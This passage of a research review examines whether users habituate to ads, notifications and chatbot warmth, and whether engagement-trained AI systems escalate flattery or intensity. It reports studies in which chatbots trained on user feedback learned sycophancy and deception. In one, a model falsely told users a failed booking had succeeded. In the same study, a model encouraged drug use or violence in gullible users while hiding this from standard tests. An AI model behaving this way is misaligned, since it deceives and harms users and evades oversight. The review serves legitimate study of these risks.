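Nobody in the study received these recommendations, though. Ayiku and colleagues scored a list as successful if it contained something the person later chose without seeing the list, so a list that would have introduced them to a new favourite counted as a failure. People with short histories are also harder to predict, which could make variety look bad for them whether or not they dislike it. The study gives a reason to doubt that a system that responds to boredom with ever more novelty would keep succeeding, but it doesn't measure boredom or test any of the three links directly.

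### Learned blindness to adverts

The best evidence from a live platform for the first link, that people respond less to the same thing after repeated exposure, comes from adverts on Google's search page. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether the adverts people have seen change their willingness to click on later ones. Google calls a drop in that willingness ads blindness.

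If one group sees more adverts than another, comparing their clicks can't isolate the effect of past exposure, because their pages differ from the first day. Google therefore ran each change for typically about three months, then gave both groups the same treatment again. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the groups had seen before. Testing the first link requires this kind of experiment, with a fixed stimulus.

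Google also tracked the change as it happened by comparing two groups. One group saw the altered page every day. The other saw it too, but Google picked new members each day from people who normally saw the ordinary page, so only the first group was used to the altered one. Across ten changes to the adverts, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, and exponential curves with a common rate fitted the movement fairly well. A weighted-average adaptation level would produce a curve of this kind.

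But habituation is probably only part of the explanation. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found that people became less willing to click on adverts after viewing or clicking poor ones, and more willing after good ones. Simple habituation should have weakened the response to good adverts too, so people seem to have been learning whether Google's adverts were worth their attention.

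A chatbot's compliments could lose their effect in the same way if a user's manager keeps sending back reports that the chatbot called "excellent". But Google measured clicks across groups of users, not how much pleasure individuals felt, so this is only an analogy.

Google responded to its findings by showing fewer and better adverts. It changed its advert auction in 2011 to take account of long-term effects, and over two years it cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues attribute the cut to the strong long-term effects they saw on smartphones. This is a documented case of the third link, in which a change in users' responses leads a company to change what it serves. But Google reduced the stimulus, much as putting more weight on the future lowered the optimal intensity in the earlier model.

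Google could do this because it had spent months measuring the effect. It would be much harder for an algorithm that learns from individual clicks. In *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019) write that one recommendation has a tiny effect on a user's long-term satisfaction compared with its effect on the next click. These small effects can take tens of thousands of steps to accumulate. They cite a YouTube experiment in which more diverse recommendations changed engagement slowly but persistently.

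This is a problem for the third link when the optimizer is an algorithm with a short horizon. The algorithm may never detect that users are tiring, so it can't deliberately respond. A product team that runs long experiments can detect this, and may then decide to show users less.

### Repeating, varying and withholding notifications

Notifications are a useful test of habituation because an app can send the same words to the same person many times. Engineers at the language-learning app Duolingo analysed about 200 million daily practice reminders sent over 34 days. They found that a reminder was especially persuasive when the learner had never seen it before, but this advantage wore off.

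Duolingo wanted an algorithm that would learn which reminder to send, but a standard bandit algorithm finds the best option and keeps repeating it. So its engineers added a rule that lowers the score of any reminder the learner has seen recently. They spaced the repetitions using the forgetting curve the app uses to measure how people learn words. Within weeks of testing the system on real users, more learners were completing lessons, and they were doing so more often.

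This example has all three links. Learners responded less to a reminder they had already seen, the app sent them a different one, and the engineers added the rule because responses faded. The result was novelty-chasing, not escalation. The algorithm chose from a pool of reminders people had written in advance, and the rule did nothing to make them more insistent. Duolingo tests new reminders and keeps only the best, so the pool could become more insistent over the years, but its account gives no evidence that this happened.

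According to Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025), models trained on engagement risked sending people too many notifications about the same friends or features. Instagram's engineers now multiply each notification's score by a penalty if it resembles one that the user received recently. Suppose a notification about a friend's story scores 0.8, but the user has just received one about the same friend. If the penalty halves the score to 0.4, a notification about somebody else that scores 0.5 goes out instead.

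Meta reports that users received significantly fewer notifications and clicked on a larger share of them. This supports the novelty form of the second link, because the system now deliberately supplies variety. Meta treats annoyance at repetition as the reason, but it doesn't report testing separately whether people's response to a fixed notification fell. At both Duolingo and Instagram, engineers had to add variety because the basic method favoured repetition.

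A company may also cut notifications for reasons unrelated to habituation. In an earlier Instagram experiment, Meta (2022) withheld a daily summary of new stories at random half the time, to learn which users opened the app only because of it. Sending the summary mainly to those users substantially reduced the number of notifications without reducing engagement. Many of the others visited regularly and would have seen the stories anyway, so they hadn't needed the summary from the start.

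Twitter tested holding back notifications more directly. In *Should I send this notification?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) worried that people who keep receiving irrelevant notifications would learn to ignore them. In Twitter's records, someone who had ignored several notifications in a row was less likely than usual to open the next. But the earlier notifications may not have caused this. For example, a person who opens notifications only at weekends will have ignored several by Friday, whatever Twitter sends.

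The researchers therefore built sending rules on different assumptions about how much of the pattern was causal. Each rule sent a notification only if doing so was expected to increase opens in the long run. They tried the rules on real users for 33 days and compared them with Twitter's existing system:

| Sending rule | Notifications sent | Share opened | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything, up to the usual daily limit | +16.78% | −11.97% | +0.41% |
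| Assume 20% of the pattern is causal | −5.79% | +7.96% | +0.20% |
| Assume 40% of the pattern is causal | −13.08% | +14.48% | −0.34% |

O'Brien and colleagues prefer the second rule, which improved all three measures even though it worked under a higher daily limit. But sending everything produced the largest gain in daily active users, and raising the limit by two notifications a day increased that gain to 0.50%. A team rewarded only for daily users would therefore have had reason to send more, even after a month of falling open rates. Restraint made business sense for Google's adverts, but companies won't automatically hold back when they see users respond less.

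The lower open rate isn't clear evidence of habituation either. When Twitter sent everything, it included notifications that its usual system would have rejected as unpromising. Judging from the figures, nearly 17% more notifications brought only about 3% more opens. The weak additions could explain that even if people responded to good notifications exactly as before. To test for habituation, Twitter would have had to finish as Google did, by sending both groups the same notifications and comparing their responses. The experiment shows what happened when the system sent more or fewer notifications, which concerns the second link, but it doesn't settle the first.

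The notification systems at Duolingo, Instagram and Twitter all chose from existing messages or posts, so they could vary what they sent but could not send anything more intense than what already existed. Meta has suggested using language models to rephrase Instagram's notifications, giving them more variety in topic, tone and timing. A model that writes its own messages would not run out of new ones. If it were trained only to get clicks, it could also learn to make messages more urgent, if that got as many clicks as making them different.

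## Training language models on user reactions and engagement

Training can make a chatbot's replies warmer, more dramatic or more flattering. Developers usually guide this training with a reward model, a second model that scores each reply. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid raters choose the better of two replies and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. A company can also build the reward model from what its users do, such as pressing a heart or continuing to chat. The chatbot then learns whatever behavior raises its score, including behavior the company didn't intend.

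### Meta's training on heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on its users' heart reactions. Meta AI users can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. When hearts were ten percentage points more common on a new user's first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This correlation doesn't show that replies that attract hearts bring people back.

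The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, 100,000 of which had received a heart. The model estimated the probability of a heart from the reply, the user's latest message and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had already tested, the model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts from live users.

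Next, the researchers trained three versions of the same Llama model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and they differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
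| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, but the tone changed in many more replies than that. Han and colleagues describe the new tone as more "positive and bubbly", with more exclamation marks, although the replies were about as long as before. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users are most likely to care about a chatbot's warmth.

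The training data happened to favor goodbyes. People often add a heart as they finish a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. Both heart-trained versions learned to end conversations, and they asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly. This behavior followed directly from the reward, but a company that wanted longer conversations would have considered it a failure.

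This experiment shows that a reward for pleasing people can make a chatbot more effusive, but the increase happened because the researchers put more weight on hearts, not because users habituated. With ten turns of history, the reward model could in principle have learned that a sixth effusive reply in one conversation gets fewer hearts than the first. It had no record of earlier conversations, so it could not have learned that a compliment had lost its effect on a user since the previous month.

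### Rewards for longer conversations and return visits

Chai, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, had already experimented with engagement rewards two years earlier. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, didn't use the reward to retrain the chatbot itself. Instead, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest. In one experiment, new users stayed with the same system for 30 days, and the researchers compared three reward models with an unassisted chatbot:

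| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, the best systems lengthened conversations by up to 70%. But in the 30-day comparison, the reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention. Teams using the same records could therefore build quite different chatbots depending on whether they were judged on conversation length or retention.

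The advantage in retention grew throughout the month, quickly at first and then more slowly. It might have shrunk if users had soon tired of the selected replies. This is only weak evidence against habituation, because return visits measure wanting better than liking. The reward model also used only roughly the last 200 words of a conversation, which gave it little information to distinguish a user's thirtieth day from their first.

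Rewarding a model for longer conversations could also favour emotional intensity. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest.

The fullest account published since then, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), also comes from Meta. It describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After releasing a version, the team collected conversations, had annotators choose the more engaging of two replies, and trained the next version on those choices. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement in week-long tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (roughly how regularly people used the characters) and 19.4% in depth (how much they used them if they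 used them at all).

The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% in the first version to 60% in the last. Emoji use also rose, spiking in versions 11 and 12. Version 12 was a failure. Depth fell by 2.9%, even though the reward model scored its replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time on user traffic. The team concluded that it had trained too hard against the reward model. After it changed the annotation guidelines and the data, emoji use fell.

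Version 11 was also full of emojis, and it raised depth by 18.2%, so emojis alone can't explain the failure. Users might have tired of them by version 12, but the test can't show this because the two versions also differed in other ways. The team reversed this part of the escalation once it noticed the problem.

Nie and colleagues also say they didn't train directly on users' behaviour because people tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. This resembles the problem with hearts, and they link it to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. They did predict whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up, but used those predictions only to help choose training examples.

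### Experiments with simulated users

A company is unlikely to let a live chatbot become dangerous just to study what it learns from its reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead used other language models to simulate users and rate the chatbot's replies. They trained the chatbot, a small Llama model, on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

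Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to win approval, and these became more extreme as training went on. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a ticket-booking tool failed, it told users the booking had gone through, because users gave bad ratings to replies that mentioned an error.

In one version of the therapy test, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the opening text described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harm in these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice, and its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change. Even a small model can therefore learn to treat people differently based on cues in its context. The same ability could lead a model to escalate with a single user, for example if its context includes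 a note that the person has chatted every day since March and no longer reacts to compliments.

The growing extremity isn't itself evidence of habituation, though, because it developed over rounds of training rather than over weeks of one person's use. Each conversation had only one or two turns, and the simulated users were as easy to please in the last round as in the first. The model was learning what a fixed audience would reward, like a recommender still learning someone's taste.

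Williams and colleagues also tried rewarding the model over up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase much beyond the level seen with one or two. They suspect their training method was too weak, so this result doesn't show that using more steps is safe.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied models competing for an audience. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each task, 20 simulated people with different personas each chose between two messages, and the researchers trained the model on the winners. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

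With the second method, Qwen's posts won about 57.5% of comparisons with those of the untrained model, where 50% would be a tie. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In one example, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. Llama's posts also became more popular, winning about 52.4% of comparisons, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. This was the only one of ten combinations of model and type of harm in which the harm did not increase.

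The training method that raised sales by 6.3% also increased misrepresentation by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches. The paper's summary pairs that sales gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the 14.0% figure comes from a different training method.

The election task comes closest to showing escalating drama. Qwen used populist rhetoric in 26.7% of its campaign statements before training and about 30% afterwards. In one example, an untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained versions warned of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

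Real people partly agreed with the simulated audience. When El and Zou asked people to compare Llama's product descriptions from before and after training, participants preferred the later ones in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But each message was a one-off. A voter may be less alarmed by a tenth warning about an assault on the Constitution than by the first, and training on isolated choices doesn't reward a model for following it with a stronger one.

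### What a model would need to learn a rising schedule

These experiments show that reward can raise the intensity of what a model writes, but none shows a model learning to raise it for one person as that person adapts. A model could learn this only if its context or memory contained signs of the user's habituation, its training data included habituated users, and its reward reflected what happened in later sessions.

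| Experiment | Information about the user's past | What earned reward | Could the users habituate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Up to ten turns of the conversation | A heart on one reply | Yes |
| Irvine and colleagues | About the last 200 words | Continuing, or not asking for another reply | Yes |
| Nie and colleagues | The current conversation | Mainly annotators' choices | Yes, but annotators gave most of the reward |
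| Williams and colleagues | A short description and the conversation | Ratings from simulated users | No |
| El and Zou | None | Choices by a simulated audience | No |

The logarithmic user from the earlier mathematical model illustrates why memory matters. This user's reaction to intensity x is ln(1 + x − a), where a is their adaptation level, and intensity carries a penalty of 0.05x², as before. If a language model can distinguish a newcomer (a = 0) from a regular (a = 3), the best intensities are 2.7 for the newcomer and 4.3 for the regular. If it can't distinguish them and trains on equal numbers of each, the best single intensity is 3.8. Newcomers then get more praise than suits them and regulars get less, but the intensity doesn't increase over time for any individual.

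The chatbots at Meta and Chai were probably in the second situation, since some of the people reacting had presumably been using the product for weeks. A chatbot that stores notes about its users could be in the first. Williams and colleagues point out that a memory feature might even let users bring out harmful behaviour through their own feedback, perhaps by accident, and that this behaviour would then appear only with those users.

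A model may need a reward that covers several sessions to learn to escalate, depending on how users respond. If their response is logarithmic, a reward for each reply is enough, provided the data include later sessions. If it is linear, the model would learn to escalate only if its reward also counted users leaving or coming back.

Long-term user retention is a hard reward to train on. A month of chatting might include a thousand replies but show only whether the user stayed or left, not which replies mattered. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this a credit-assignment problem and say it pushes developers towards quick, plentiful signals, such as which of two replies someone prefers within a single session.

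Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer a mode trained on delayed outcomes, including regret and progress towards the user's goals, partly because people habituate and momentary boosts may not lead to lasting improvements. Like rewarding return visits, their proposal would extend the reward across sessions, but it need not encourage escalation. A model rewarded for low regret a month later could do well by praising less, whereas rewarding only return visits would encourage a model to keep the user's reaction strong enough that they don't leave.

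### When users of the last version choose the next

Stimulation can escalate from one release to the next without memory or a reward that covers several sessions, if raters are already used to the current version. As an illustration, suppose that a company releases a chatbot each year with a fixed level of warmth. By the end of the year, raters' adaptation level has reached the warmth of the version they have been using. They score each candidate for the next release as the logarithmic user would, by their reaction minus their annoyance at gushing, and the company releases the candidate with the highest score.

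The first raters are newcomers, so they prefer a warmth of 2.7. A year later, the same chatbot feels neutral to them and scores −0.36, which is just the annoyance. A candidate at 4.1 scores about 0.03 and one at 6 scores −0.34, so the company chooses 4.1. Repeating the process gives:

| Release | Raters' adaptation level | Warmth that regular users choose | Warmth that newcomers choose |
|---|---|---|---|
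| 1 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 2.7 |

The climb slows as annoyance grows and would eventually level off at 10, or at about 5.7 if half of the raters in every round were newcomers. A company could therefore limit this kind of escalation by recruiting newcomers as raters, without changing how it trains the model.

Each release in this example beats the previous one in a fair test, but regular users end up worse off. Once they have adapted to a version, they no longer feel its warmth but still feel the annoyance. They score the first release about −0.4 after a year of use and the fifth −2.0 after the same time. A week-long test would miss the decline if adaptation took months. Testing newcomers would reveal the problem at once, because they give the first release 0.94 and the fifth −0.04.

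Nie and colleagues' 15 versions fit this pattern in some ways, since most releases won week-long tests and replies became more positive overall. But the first version may have been less warm than most people wanted. Versions can also inherit a style from their predecessors. Nie and colleagues trained a model on existing conversations while hiding all emojis from the reward model, so using emojis could not increase the reward. Average emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns, which would happen even if no user had habituated.

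Their reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in live chats 60.8% of the time for that month's batch, but only 50–51% of the time, about chance, for the next three batches. A change in the conversations and replies is a more likely cause than annotators growing used to the chatbot's style. If annotators had reversed their tastes, training on the later choices should have made predictions of the September ones worse, but reward models also trained on the later batches predicted the September choices slightly better than the original had.

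### What laboratories publish, and a decisive experiment

Meta discloses an unusual amount in its papers. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that character training, the part of training that gives a chatbot its personality, was "largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid 2026". Researchers outside the companies don't know character training's main trade-offs or how much it affects measures of engagement.

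Anthropic has said that its model writes questions relevant to a desired trait, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they show the trait. Anthropic also publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec; both describe intended behaviour. But as Lambert points out, outsiders can't tell how much effort a company puts into making a model follow such a document. To assess escalation from one release to the next, they would also need to know how long the raters had been using the previous version and whether retention influenced which candidate the company released.

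An experiment on within-user escalation could begin with simulated users. Researchers would train eight copies of one open model, covering every combination of three choices:

- The model either has a memory of earlier sessions or starts fresh each time.
- Its reward comes either from reactions to single replies or from whether the user is still returning after 30 simulated days.
- The simulated users either adapt to praise or respond to it in the same way throughout.

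After training, the researchers would stop updating the models and send them identical messages, changing only the information about the user in the context. One user would be new, one a regular who still enjoys praise, and one a regular whose reactions have faded. A fourth would have lost interest and then spent a month away. If a model has learned to escalate when users habituate, it should praise the third user most strongly. If it praises both current regulars equally, it is responding to the length of the relationship instead. The copies trained on users who never adapt would show how much escalation comes from other causes.

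This would show whether training can produce such a schedule, but finding out whether it would in practice requires real people. Researchers could retrain the chatbot on volunteers' reactions over two or three months, with a limit on how effusive it could become. They would also need to repeat exactly the same level of warmth weeks apart to check that the volunteers' responses had faded. Persona vectors, which Lambert describes, could help. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, and adding more or less of it strengthens or weakens the trait.

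Researchers could test for escalation between releases by developing two lines of chatbots from the same starting model over five or six rounds. In one line, people who had used the latest version for a month would choose the next version. In the other, newcomers would choose every time. Both lines would train on the same conversations, with replies from earlier versions removed so that neither line could inherit their style. If only the first line became warmer, adaptation would be the likely cause. The researchers could then ask that line's raters to take a month off from chatbots and choose again. If adaptation had caused the increase in warmth, the raters should now prefer a less warm version.

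## Trials of chatbot use over several weeks

Kirk and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people habituate to a chatbot's warmth. They kept the warmth constant for each person for a month and asked after every conversation how engaging the chatbot was. The trial tests the first step in the escalation argument, that people habituate, with something much closer to flattery than a repeated song or a loud tone. The chatbot didn't learn from people's reactions, so the trial can't show whether a system would respond to habituation.

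### Holding warmth constant for a month

The researchers recruited a census-matched sample of 2,026 UK adults and paid them to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes on 20 weekdays. About 89% finished, so bored people dropping out can't have distorted the results much.

The researchers controlled warmth by training a steering vector, similar to the persona vectors described earlier, for the open model Llama-3.1-70B. Adding the vector at full strength (+1) made the model joke, express emotion, claim experiences of its own and confide in the user. Subtracting it at full strength (−1) made the model cold and formal. The other strengths were −0.5, 0 and +0.5. Each participant was randomly assigned one strength and kept it throughout.

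Kirk and colleagues call this trait "relationship-seeking", and it overlaps with flattery. The model's average sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% over a slightly wider range of strengths, from −1.5 to +1.5.

Written instructions would have been a less stable way to set the warmth. When simulated users asked for a less friendly manner, the warmth of models that had only been told to be warm fell by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model's changed by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study with 297 people, relationship-seeking behaviour rose linearly with the strength of the steering vector, so equal increases in strength produced roughly equal increases in warmth.

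The researchers also gave some people emotional and personal topics and others UK policy debates, and let some of the chatbots see earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same pool had one conversation and answered questions again a month later. Because the researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random, comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence than comparisons within the month-long trial.

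### Liking fell while wanting grew

After the first conversation, people rated the warm models (+0.5 and +1) more engaging than the cold ones (−0.5 and −1) by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points.

The warm models' advantage in ratings over the cold models shrank by 62%, but only about half of that change came from people tiring of warmth. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per conversation, or about 3 points over the month, and this small fall is the direct evidence of habituation. The rest of the change came from ratings of the cold models, which rose by 0.19 points per conversation.

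Ratings of helpfulness held steady. If participants had simply grown bored with the trial or begun rating more strictly, their ratings of helpfulness and of the cold models would probably have fallen too.

A shifting adaptation level could explain why the two groups' ratings converged. If people arrive expecting a moderately friendly chatbot, a warm one exceeds their expectations and a cold one disappoints them, until both seem normal. But the ratings would also converge if people's reactions weakened in general. Only switching people to a chatbot with a different level of warmth could distinguish these explanations, and nobody in this trial switched.

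The effect of the conversation topic faded in a similar way. Emotional conversations started out 2.7 points more engaging than political ones, but this advantage shrank by 0.22 points with each conversation, so it would have been gone after about 12. Some people may have run out of personal matters they wanted to discuss. Giving the chatbot a memory might have let it vary the conversation, but this made no difference to its appeal, although 84% of the people who had this feature noticed that their chatbot was personalized.

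The trial's other measures moved in different directions:

| Measure, out of 100 | Warm models compared with cold | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | 11 points higher at first, 4 at the end | Fell for warm models, rose for cold ones |
| Helpfulness | No clear difference | Steady |
| Mood just after a conversation | 2.9 higher | Fell for warm models |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 higher | Fell by 1.7 a week, and faster with warmth |
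| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 higher | Rose by 1.9 a week, and faster with warmth |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 higher at the end | Compared only before and after |

Kirk and colleagues treat sadness at parting from the chatbot as a sign of wanting it. Participants grew sadder to stop talking to the chatbot even as they felt less understood by it. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when they were about to lose access, so it may be a reaction to the ending more than a desire that built up steadily over the month.

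At the end, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately for the same pay. After a month of conversations, 44% chose to say goodbye, compared with 28% in the single-conversation study. Saying goodbye took extra time, so the choice is better evidence of attachment than a survey answer. But on average, people with warm chatbots were no more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones. The coldest model had an unusually high rate of goodbyes, which the researchers think might reflect curiosity about how it would respond.

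The researchers also estimated a separate trend for each person, and found that 23% wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. Some people would show this pattern by chance, so the figure alone is not evidence of a distinct group at risk of dependence. Across the trial, wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for about 43%. If these trends had been unrelated, about 29% of people would have shown both. The observed 23% is lower, so liking and wanting moved in the same direction somewhat more often than chance would predict.

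The difference between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence that warmth matters. For every 20 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one additional person wanted it more while liking it less. When the warm chatbot discussed emotional topics and the cold one discussed politics, the difference was one additional person for every 12.

After a month, chatbot use had not noticeably improved people's emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing combined) or social health (loneliness and social connection combined), and warm and cold chatbots had no detectably different effects on either. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.09 standard deviations. The emotional-topics group had about the same emotional health as people in the single-conversation study, while the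 politics group had better emotional health. The researchers therefore suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time people could have spent on something better.

### Would more warmth restore the appeal?

Averaged over the month, people found the model most engaging at a moderate warmth strength of about +0.5, and they rated it lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this reaction to the uncanny valley, the unease that people can feel about a robot that looks almost human. A company whose users are tiring of a moderately warm chatbot therefore can't assume that making it much warmer would win them back.

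The equation that the researchers fitted to the ratings implies that the preferred level of warmth fell over time, whereas escalation would have raised it. This is an inference from the equation, not a result they report. In the equation, engagingness rises with warmth up to a peak and then falls. The tilt of this curve can change over time, but its curvature is fixed. As the advantage of warm models shrank, the curve tilted towards the cold end, which moved its peak towards less warmth.

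A simplified calculation suggests how far the best strength could shift. Suppose the curve is a parabola, E = aλ − bλ², where λ is the strength of the vector and E is engagingness relative to the unsteered model. The warm models have an average strength of 0.75 and the cold ones −0.75, so the gap in engagingness between them is 1.5a. The gap is 11 points in the first conversation, which gives a = 7.3, and 4 points in the twentieth, which gives a = 2.7. The best strength is a/2b. If it averages 0.5 over the month, b is 5, and the best strength falls from about 0.7 in the first conversation to 0.3 in the twentieth. The equation in the trial also has a cubic term, which would make the shift smaller.

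This is inconclusive because the equation would miss some patterns. For example, the model at +1 might have risen relative to the one at +0.5 while both fell relative to the cold models. The data are public, so anyone could check for such patterns by fitting a separate curve to each week's data.

Even that analysis would compare people who stayed at +1 all month with people who stayed at +0.5. Escalation depends on how someone used to +0.5 reacts when the chatbot moves to +1. This person might enjoy the change or find it as off-putting as the people who started at +1 did.

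A steering vector would make this easy to test. After two weeks at +0.5, researchers could randomly assign people to stay there, move to +0.75 or move to +0.25. If people's adaptation level had risen, the +0.75 group should enjoy the chatbot more for a while and the +0.25 group should be disappointed. If their responses to warmth had dulled, neither change would affect their enjoyment much. The researchers would need to keep the +0.75 group at that setting for several more weeks to see whether its enjoyment faded again.

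The trial also indirectly tests escalation between releases, which requires regular users to favour extra warmth more strongly than newcomers do. People who already used AI heavily reported a much stronger wish for future AI companionship, by about 20 points, than people who had rarely or never used it. But Kirk and colleagues found no sign that the two groups responded differently to the combination of warmth and emotional conversation. They ran 104 tests for differences of this kind, covering many personal characteristics, and none remained significant after correction for multiple testing. This is weak evidence against escalation between releases, because heavy use of AI in general isn't the same as a year with one warm chatbot.

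### What return visits would reward

After a month, people who had used warm chatbots were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. If that interest led people to return, a team judged on retention would look successful even as its users enjoyed the conversations less.

This would reward the company for keeping its chatbot warm, but wouldn't necessarily push the company to keep making it warmer, especially since users' wish for future companionship also peaked at moderate warmth.

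Participants who were lonelier or more isolated at the start found the chatbot less engaging, by 2.9 points for each standard deviation of worse social health, but wanted future AI companionship more, by 3.2 points. Judging satisfaction by return visits could therefore be misleading, because these participants might be counted among the chatbot's most satisfied users.

The trial can't show who would return by choice, because it paid people to return every weekday. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a follow-up survey of 439 people whose chatbot use was not scheduled in this way. Those who had interacted with a social chatbot more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it later (odds ratio 1.95). Using it for companionship, or disclosing more to it, did not significantly predict continued use. The study was observational, so intensive users may have continued because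 of who they were rather than because their earlier use made them want more.

### Affirmation that doesn't wear off

Another large trial makes the case for habituation less clear. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to four groups. People in three of the groups had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the fourth group had no chatbot. The sycophantic version actively affirmed the user's views and reasoning, the neutral one gave several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the user's views. All three had the same instructions about tone.

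People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than the others from the start, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. It grew more slowly in the neutral group. Other ratings from each session, including how people felt and how certain they were of their views, stayed flat or declined slightly. In the British trial, by contrast, people felt less understood as the weeks went on, and the decline was steepest with the warmest chatbots.

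The trials may disagree because their chatbots offered different things. For each session of the American trial, participants chose one of 16 personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship. The chatbot affirmed something specific and usually new each time. The British chatbots had a warm manner that carried over from one conversation to the next. People may tire of a chatbot's jokes and professed feelings sooner than of hearing that they are right. The lab finding that people stay interested when there are new details to notice would support this explanation, but neither trial tests it.

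The measures and schedules also differed. Kirk and colleagues asked about understanding once a week and combined it with feelings of connection. Their participants had 20 conversations, compared with 12 in the American trial, which might have found a decline if it had run longer.

If the same level of affirmation keeps working, a company has no need to increase it to offset habituation. Its chatbot could still keep telling users they are right for months, with the same harmful effect on their judgement.

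Ibrahim and colleagues found a possible change in what people expected of other people. The sycophantic group was slightly less satisfied with its real-world social interactions than the neutral group, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. Its members also felt nearly as understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The researchers suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot can raise people's expectations of human relationships.

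This resembles a rising adaptation level, except that friends and family now fall short of it. In the simple mathematical model, the optimizer kept escalating because the user would leave if the felt response dropped too far. But if steady affirmation makes alternatives less satisfying, people have less reason to leave, and the chatbot can keep them without becoming more effusive. This is speculative, because the sycophantic group didn't spend less time with other people.

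In ordinary products, a chatbot's manner can change over weeks even if the user hasn't habituated. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study in which 38 people talked with a chatbot over two weeks, and reports that information a model has about a user can make it more agreeable towards them. Someone looking only at chat logs might see flattery increase over time and conclude that the user had become harder to please. This couldn't have affected the American trial, which reset the chatbot's history after every conversation.

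### Smaller trials and longer surveys

Other studies followed people for weeks or months, but most focused on relationships and wellbeing, not on whether the chatbot became less enjoyable. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships, consistent with the British trial's finding of no benefit.

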